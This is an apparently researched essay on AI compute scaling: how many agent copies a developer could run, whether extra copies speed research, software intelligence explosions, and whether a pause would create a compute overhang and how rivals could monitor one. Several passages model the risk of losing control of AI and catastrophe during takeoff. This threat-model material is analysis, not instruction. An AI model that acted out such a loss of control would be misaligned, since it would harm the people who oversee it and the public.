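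By a rough calculation, one developer could run a million or more copies without taking chips from anyone else. If OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold again in 2026, it would reach about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, which matches the FLOP/s of 2.7 million GB300s. At one to five agents per GB300, the range implied for the most capable models, this fleet could run about 3 to 14 million agents. The true number would be lower because many of the chips are older. If OpenAI used 44% of the fleet for agents, the share it used to run models in 2025, it could run between one and six million. By comparison, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the leading AI companies together had about 10,000 employees.

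## Does adding copies speed up research in proportion?

If one developer can run a million or more agents, it can give each of them a different customer to serve. Putting them all to work on one research problem is harder. The simplest way is to let every copy attempt the problem separately. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

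1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, 100 copies making one attempt each have a 63% chance of solving it. If an attempt takes a day, one copy that keeps trying needs 100 days on average, and 100 copies need about 1.6 days. A thousand copies almost always succeed on the first day, making them 100 times as fast as one copy, and about ten of them find a solution when only one is needed. More copies could not be faster than that, because each attempt takes a day.

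Somebody must also be able to recognise the right answer. If a thousand copies produce ten correct answers and 990 wrong ones, choosing one at random gives the same 1% chance of success as a single attempt. A test that passes every correct answer and one in a hundred wrong ones would leave about ten of each, so a random choice among them would be right about half the time. Taking a vote works only if the right answer is the most common one.

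Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had language models attempt the same problems repeatedly. The share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept rising as the number of attempts grew ten-thousandfold. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% with one attempt at each bug and 56% with 250. The 56% beat the best system of the time, which fixed 43% with one attempt. These gains were directly useful in programming and formal proofs, where a computer can check the answers.

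The model fixed some faults easily and had almost no chance on others. If it had had a 15.9% chance on every fault, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. Brown and colleagues found that the share of solved problems often rises with the logarithm of the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, that is about 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computation.

### Two proofs that divided well

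By 2026, developers also had teams of agents that built on each other's work. In August, Anthropic used dozens of copies of its model Claude to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Mathematicians expected to need years to translate it into Lean, but the agents took 11 days. They proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems and wrote about six billion tokens. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would have needed almost two years, although it might have wasted less work.

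Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes a single tree of mathematical statements, linked by proofs, that people and agents can work on in parallel. The agents used the tree to decide what to prove next. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that before working on a statement, they usually had other agents check that it was true as written, and that this caught several false statements early.

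The company Axiom Math used agents to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The agents started from a plan with about a hundred milestones, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

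Both projects began with a proof that people had already found, so the main steps were known. The work divided easily because agents need only a theorem's statement to use it. One agent can build on a theorem while another is still proving it, at the risk that it turns out to be false. Lean checks each finished piece, so the agents don't have to reread or trust each other's proofs.

The agents also had little to send each other, so they did not need closely linked machines. In a smaller experiment at Anthropic, agents running on three personal subscriptions collaborated entirely through Prove2Me. They formalised a theorem about sums of three prime numbers in three days.

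Original research rarely comes with such a plan, because the next question often depends on the last answer. Even in the classification project, the agents' work exposed a flaw in one published argument, and the team had to find another route. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Anthropic's result but everything about what formalisation can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

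*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that plentiful AI labour will speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than particle physics or drug development, which need slow or expensive physical experiments.

### How large is the parallelisation penalty?

Economists describe the progress of a whole field with a formula from growth theory:

rate of improvement = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

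A is the level of technology, R is the research effort and δ is a constant. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. λ sets the penalty for doing research in parallel. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart. He thinks this may make its research something like 1.9 times as fast if their AIs are equally capable. Since 1.9 is about 3.5 raised to the power 0.51, the implied exponent is 0.51. It covers all uses of extra chips, including running more experiments as well as more AI researchers.

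Adding only researchers should help less. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, sets λ at 0.6 and credits labour with half of all software progress and computing power for experiments with the other half. The exponent for extra labour alone is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and Davidson and Houlden consider anything from 0.15 to 0.6 plausible. If a company with 2,000 researchers added two million copies of equal ability, it would have about a thousand times as much labour:

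| Exponent | Research speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 63 |
| 1 (no penalty) | 10 | 1,000 |

Making copies faster helps research more than adding copies, because extra copies duplicate some of each other's work. In Forethought's calculation, 30 times as many researchers speed up software progress 2.8-fold, while researchers who think 30 times as fast speed it up 5.5-fold. This affects how an owner should use a fixed set of chips. In Dean's example, running 1,000 fast copies instead of 440,000 slow ones cut the chips' total output to a fifteenth. If progress scales as in Forethought's calculation, the fast copies would still make nearly 90% as much research progress as the slow ones.

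None of these exponents comes from a direct measurement. Tadepalli explains that researchers cannot work out λ by itself from past data. If research effort and technology grew steadily, their growth rates determine only the ratio of λ to β. The same history would fit λ and β both equal to 0.3 or both equal to 0.9. But a hardware overhang could cause a sudden jump in research effort. If effort grew a thousandfold, progress would become 8 times as fast in the first case and 500 times as fast in the second.

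Forecasters therefore also ask researchers for their guesses. One survey asked five AI researchers to imagine that a company replaced each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which would multiply research labour by 900. They expected overall AI progress to become between 2 and 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Forethought converts this to a tenfold speed-up in software progress, while its own formula gives 15. Its final estimate has a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, far less than the increase in labour.

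Tadepalli also objects to treating research effort as a single quantity. The standard formula implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In his own model, AI can do some research tasks and not others, and extra copies cannot do the tasks that only people can do. Even with unlimited copies, research effort can grow at most by a factor of

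(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61. With that value, unlimited copies that can do half the tasks increase research effort about sixfold, and copies that can do 90% of them increase it about 370-fold. If tasks cannot replace each other at all, σ is zero and the limits are only 2 and 10, the same as in Amdahl's law.

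### Do extra copies need extra experiments?

Much AI research consists of training trial models, and extra researchers don't make those models train faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development computing power for experiments and only 10% for the final training runs of its products.

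Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies have enough researchers but too little computing power for experiments. It quotes a member of Google's Gemini team, who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster" with ten times the computing power. AI systems doing research would run on the same chips as the experiments, so each copy would reduce the number of ideas a company could test. The article concludes that a company should run copies only if their ideas are better than those of its best people.

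Developers have since decided otherwise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI programmers had grown 100-fold in six months. To grow that much, the share must have started below 1%, so it may still be small. Running AI programmers can also be a good use of chips even when people choose all the experiments, because it frees them from other work.

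Forethought's formula gives an intermediate estimate. If AI did all the research labour, a company would make the fastest progress by using half its research chips to run copies of the AI and half to run experiments. With that split, ten times as many chips would make research about four times as fast. Ten times as many copies, with no more chips for experiments, would only double its speed.

This assumes that labour can partly make up for a lack of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far it can in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They gathered 27 company-years of data on wages, staff numbers and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages during this time. If companies responded by buying far more of it per employee, that would suggest that one can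 replace the other. They expressed the result as an elasticity of substitution (σ), which is the percentage by which the ratio of computing power to labour rises when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power.

Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave a σ of 2.58, which means that labour and computing power can easily replace each other. But a realistic test of a new idea requires more computation as models grow, so Whitfill and Wu tried a second model that counts how many experiments near the size of the latest models a company can afford. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages. The second model gave a σ of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra labour would be useless without more experiments.

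The difference is enormous for anyone planning to run many copies. Suppose labour grows a thousandfold while the other input stays fixed, and the two have equal weight in the formula:

| σ | Growth in research effort | Research speed if λ is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 1.5 |
| 1 (Forethought's assumption) | 32-fold | 8 |
| 2.58 | 330-fold | 32 |

The data are too weak to choose between these rows. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year which implies that experiments used nine times as much computing power as final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, the second result could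 be badly distorted. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

People who expect copies to help point out that good researchers waste fewer experiments, because they can choose tests more carefully, find bugs before a run starts and learn more from small models. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought they would progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. That implies an exponent of 0.22 for computing power, while the Gemini researcher's guess implies 0.70. Forethought adds that rising computing power hasn't increased the number of full-size experiments companies can run, because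 the models have grown too. Keeping computing power fixed may therefore slow research less than it seems.

Sceptics reply that some ideas help only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found that algorithms for the initial stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales, but only 1.5-fold at small ones. If new algorithms keep needing larger training runs to be useful, even brilliant AI researchers would eventually stop making progress with a fixed set of chips. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that computing power, not labour, limits progress in algorithms. They acknowledge that their model would stop working if AI began to improve its own software fast enough without more chips.

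### Could software progress sustain itself?

Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then improve the software further. If this loop accelerates, forecasters call it a software intelligence explosion. It may slow down instead, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. In Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 paper for Forethought, the outcome depends on r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of total effort takes twice as much research as the one before, so progress accelerates only if the software becomes more than twice as good each time. If r is 1.2, the software becomes about 2.3 times as good and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, it becomes only about 1.7 times as good and progress slows.

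Tadepalli compares his own estimate of r with others:

| Basis of the estimate | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson, several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Forethought, computer vision with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli, cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

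Most of the ranges include 1, so they allow either outcome. Forethought's value also depends heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden started at 1.4, the number of times the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled for each doubling of researchers. They raised this to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, and to 4 to include improvements made after training. They then lowered it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer find easy gains by moving to ever-larger machines, and to 1.2 because ideas would be harder to find by 2030. Each of these changes is larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1.

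Davidson and Houlden then simulated what happens after AI takes over all AI research while computing power stays fixed. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. They assumed that software accounts for half of normal progress, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements. At their median eightfold speed-up, those improvements take about nine months.

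Most of this speed comes from the initial jump. With the median values, each doubling of software at first takes only about 3% less time than the one before. The outcome of the first year therefore depends mainly on how much a sudden supply of fast copies speeds up research, and the uncertainty about λ and experiments matters most there.

Tadepalli's model also requires the cost of running AI to fall quickly enough and the share of tasks AI can do to grow quickly enough. If only the cost falls, the company ends up with a huge number of copies waiting for people to do the remaining tasks. If only the share of tasks grows, the same number of copies has to cover more work.

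He used METR's time horizons to estimate growth in the range of tasks and got 3.45, well above the threshold of 1 for an explosion. The fall in cost barely passed, at 1.07, because efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year while the number of researchers grew about 2.4-fold. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading this as a probability because the inputs are so uncertain. His model also leaves out computing power for experiments and training, so it wouldn't resolve the sceptics' objection even if the percentage were much higher.

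Cunningham and colleagues used reports from AI companies to estimate whether AI speeds up research enough to sustain its own progress. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. By their rough calculation, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive, which over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true return was probably lower still.

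They also think the return has been rising, and an average over more than a year could hide a recent increase. Their result is compatible with Lifland and colleagues' November estimate that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. AI can speed up research well before the feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating on a fixed number of chips, and developers are still adding chips.

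## Would a pause in AI development create an overhang?

Developers are still adding chips, and factories might keep making them even if governments paused AI development. Developers would then have far more computing power after the pause than before. AI might improve so fast that the pause gained little time, or made the next stage more dangerous. During the five-year ban that AI Impacts imagines, safety researchers would have no new models to study and society would have no new AI to get used to. Several years of progress would then arrive in a short time.

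Altman may have had this in mind when he linked short timelines to a smaller compute overhang. People who favour slowing AI down worry about it too. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the AI Futures Project warns that chips left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended. Gan adds that Bostrom lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause could backfire.

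### What exactly stops?

A pause could stop the largest training runs, all research into more capable AI, or the production of chips:

| What stops | Number of chips | Algorithms | When the pause ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest training runs | keeps growing | keep improving through small experiments | developers can start much larger runs with better methods |
| All research into more capable AI | keeps growing | stand still | research restarts where it stopped, but goes faster |
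| Chip production | stays the same | keep improving | no extra chips are waiting |

Capping the largest training runs leaves developers with the most catching up to do afterwards, while limiting the supply of chips leaves them with the least. In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts notes that making computing power more expensive creates no overhang, because developers have no stock of cheap chips to use later.

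Slower growth in computing power can still delay AI progress for years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates when AI will be able to complete month-long software tasks half the time. If computing power grew only as fast as OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts implied, the estimated date would move from 2029 to 2033, assuming no software intelligence explosion.

### How large would the jump be?

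Suppose computing power doubles every six months and the speed of research grows as its square root. A two-year pause then gives developers 16 times as much computing power and makes research four times as fast. If computing power instead grows at the measured rate of 2.6-fold a year, the same pause gives them 6.8 times as much and makes research 2.6 times as fast.

These figures describe how fast research goes after the pause, not how far AI has advanced. The work that developers would have done during the pause is still undone. Gan models a takeoff that begins with AI that can automate programming and ends with AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. It takes 18 months without a pause. If all research into more capable AI stops at the start and later resumes, Gan's equations give the following results:

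| Growth in computing power | Length of pause | Takeoff after the pause | Final delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every six months | 1 year | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| Doubling every six months | 2 years | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 2.6-fold a year | 1 year | 12.6 months | 6.6 months |
| 2.6-fold a year | 2 years | 8.5 months | 14.5 months |

With the faster growth, a two-year pause therefore delays the end of the takeoff by about one year, but it also makes the takeoff much more abrupt. Progress in this model accelerates as AI helps with research, so the second half of the takeoff takes about three months without a pause and about six weeks after a two-year pause.

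The square-root rule assumes that developers can use all the extra chips for research. Developers could quickly use the chips for small experiments or to run more copies of existing models. Training one model 16 times as large would be harder, since chips bought during the pause might be scattered over many sites. Developers also learn from each training run. AI Impacts argues that a 10^28 FLOP run would go better for a company that had completed a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier.

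In *Taboo “compute overhang”*, Zach Stein-Perlman advises avoiding the term "overhang" or defining it each time, because people use it in so many senses. He thinks the best single definition would be how much developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. By that definition, a country could have 16 times as many chips after a pause but a much smaller overhang.

### Is catching up quickly more dangerous?

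Stein-Perlman thinks time is most valuable just before AI becomes very dangerous, because researchers then have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of the problem. On this view, an early pause would not be worthwhile if it shortened the final months before that point.

Gan's model divides the danger of losing control of AI into two parts. The first comes from having a powerful AI in use, and grows with every month it runs. The second comes from training a stronger AI, and depends on how much capability increases, however long the increase takes. Catching up faster after a pause reduces the first danger because the world spends less time at each level of capability.

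In Gan's scenario, which borrows its main figures from the AI Futures Project, a takeoff without a pause has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Even if safety research is useless, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance to about 70%, because the early model is not very dangerous to keep in use and developers later pass quickly through the more dangerous capability levels. Under the same assumption, a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because a more dangerous model stays in use during the pause.

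This result depends on the assumption that a large jump is no more dangerous when it happens fast. People who worry about an overhang think a faster jump is more dangerous because it leaves less time to notice mistakes. Gan acknowledges that catching up could add risk if danger rose more than proportionally with speed.

Developers also don't have to use all their new chips to catch up. In the scenario, a company normally spends half its computing power on making AI more capable. After a one-year pause, it has four times as much computing power, so it could repeat the original 18-month path using only an eighth of it. That would free three eighths of its chips for safety research.

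Gan also works out a stricter plan, in which the company spends the whole year on safety research and then follows its original development path, with all its spare computing power still going to safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. But customers would get nothing for 30 months, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. A company would also need a strong reason, such as a law, to keep its research at the old speed.

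Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This favours slowing down later, when models are more useful to study, whereas Gan's calculation for the case where safety research is useless favours an early pause. The better date depends on how much researchers can learn in the extra time.

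### How long could two rivals keep a pause?

Growing computing power also makes cheating on a pause between countries more attractive. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. If the leader stopped on its own, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, longer than its original lag, because it has fewer ideas left to copy as it gets closer.

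If both countries pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but both keep adding chips. A follower that secretly resumed work after one year would catch up in 8.61 months, and one that resumed after two years would catch up in 5.74 months. The time falls by only about half even though computing power has grown 16-fold, because research speed grows only fourfold and extra chips do not help the follower copy ideas faster.

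The leader must detect the cheating and restart its own research within that time. The shorter the time, the more intensive the monitoring has to be, and each country will pay only so much for it. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1 for an open race. If the follower could catch up in w months, inspectors must be able to detect cheating at a rate of at least

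ln((3.2 − 1) / (2.5 − 1)) / w = 0.383 / w

findings a month to make cheating unattractive. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing. Monitoring costs 27 for each unit of this rate, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The two rates are equal when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up, which happens in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, monitoring strong enough to prevent cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

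The exact date depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | it never works |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | it never works |

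Refitting the model to growth of 2.6-fold a year, with the same six-month lag and initial catch-up time of 12 months, moves the date to about month 26. If the countries also agreed to stop adding chips, the catch-up time would not shrink.

Gan has no evidence for how much countries value survival and control, which determines the payoffs. Gan also assumes that a follower wins the race by overtaking the paused leader, but it might not. In the example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause still reaches the final level of AI after the leader, even if the leader doesn't respond until the pause ends. When Gan replaces the risks chosen for the example with those from the AI Futures Project's scenario, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, restarting would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat.

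Monitoring can also deter cheating without reliably catching it. At the minimum level, a cheater has only a 32% chance of being caught in time. That is enough to make cheating a bad bet on average, but a country that tried it would still succeed about two times in three.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for a much longer pause, from 2035 to 2040. If computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, it would increase about 119-fold over those five years, and research speed would increase about 11-fold. Under the plan, each country would declare its chips, inspectors would count them, and training would take place only in audited clusters. Gan's results suggest that such a pause would also need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips.

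### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

Jeffrey Heninger looked for jumps of this kind in a 2023 study for AI Impacts. He searched 21 case studies of technological progress and 135 datasets on the cost and production of different technologies. He wanted cases where something external, such as a war or a law, had stopped a technology while one of its main inputs kept improving. An overhang would appear as a pause followed by unusually fast growth back to the old trend.

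The land speed record came closest to showing an overhang. It stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and rose little until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once private buyers could get these engines, jet-powered cars raised the record rapidly for two years. But the record never quite returned to its earlier trend, and progress soon stopped again. Few people spent much money on such cars, so a more important technology might have adopted a similar advance sooner.

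Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators also slowed and then sped up, but for technical reasons. Engineers had reached the limits of one design and needed time to develop the next. One new generation of optical cables required three changes at once, so it arrived late and brought a larger improvement. These delays resemble waiting for a missing software insight more than a government ban.

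Heninger also considered Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Manufacturing improved during those years, so alcohol might have become much cheaper when the ban ended. He found no reliable data on production costs, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden drop in price. Readers of the study proposed the navies between the world wars as another example. Heninger thought something similar might have happened with the American navy but not with those of the other great powers, and that international politics explained most of the changes.

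He concluded that after a pause, AI development would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one. One reason is that governments rarely lift a ban completely. Scientists halted certain genetic experiments in 1974 and allowed most of them again after a conference in 1975, but under stricter rules than before. A ban may also drive away investors and researchers, and the researchers would take longer than the investors to return.

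This is useful evidence against treating a jump as inevitable, but it's weaker than the number of datasets suggests. Very few of those technologies tested the idea by stopping for an external reason, and the best test did show a partial jump. A commenter on the study at AI Impacts also objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited mainly by computing power.

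Heninger's final reason is that a ban could slow the production and improvement of chips, leaving fewer for developers to use afterwards. AI is one of the largest markets for GPUs and the only market for TPUs, whereas demand from builders of fast cars mattered little to makers of jet engines.

How much a pause slowed chip sales would depend on what companies could still do. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes one option, a temporary pause during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. They would still earn money from their chips and have reasons to buy more. A ban on using the models would reduce chip sales much more, so it would probably leave a smaller overhang.

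### What would the slowdowns of 2026 do?

Larsen and Dean propose reducing the computing power that companies spend on improving AI without stopping the work altogether. In Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a company would log what its chips are doing, publish the totals and have an independent auditor check them. It would then move chips from capabilities research to other work:

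| Use of computing power | Example before | Example after |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI more capable | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers, excluding data later used for training | 17% | 50% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The published figures don't quite add up to 100%. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping the first category at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to make AI safe, and would use it to prepare a more lasting policy.

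By the square-root rule, cutting the share from 66% to 15% would roughly halve the speed of research. Lifting the cap all at once would give researchers 4.4 times as much computing power and about double their speed, so the proposal would itself create a small overhang. A government could avoid the jump by raising the cap gradually. Growth in computing power would also offset the cut. At 2.6-fold growth a year, 15% of a company's computing power would match what it originally used for this research after about a year and a half.

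Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic took a step much smaller than a pause, delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. It also moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

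The AI Futures Project modelled the delay and found it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers this a slight underestimate. Developers would make up more than nine tenths of the lost time, compared with about half in Gan's example of a two-year pause. The main difference is that Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay. When the training run starts, it could use better methods and, if computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, about 12% more computing power.

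Lifland expects a larger effect from Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. If the company did this throughout takeoff, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has suggested that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Developers would have to wait before using each new model to help build the next, so extra chips could not make up for the delay as easily as they can for one late training run.
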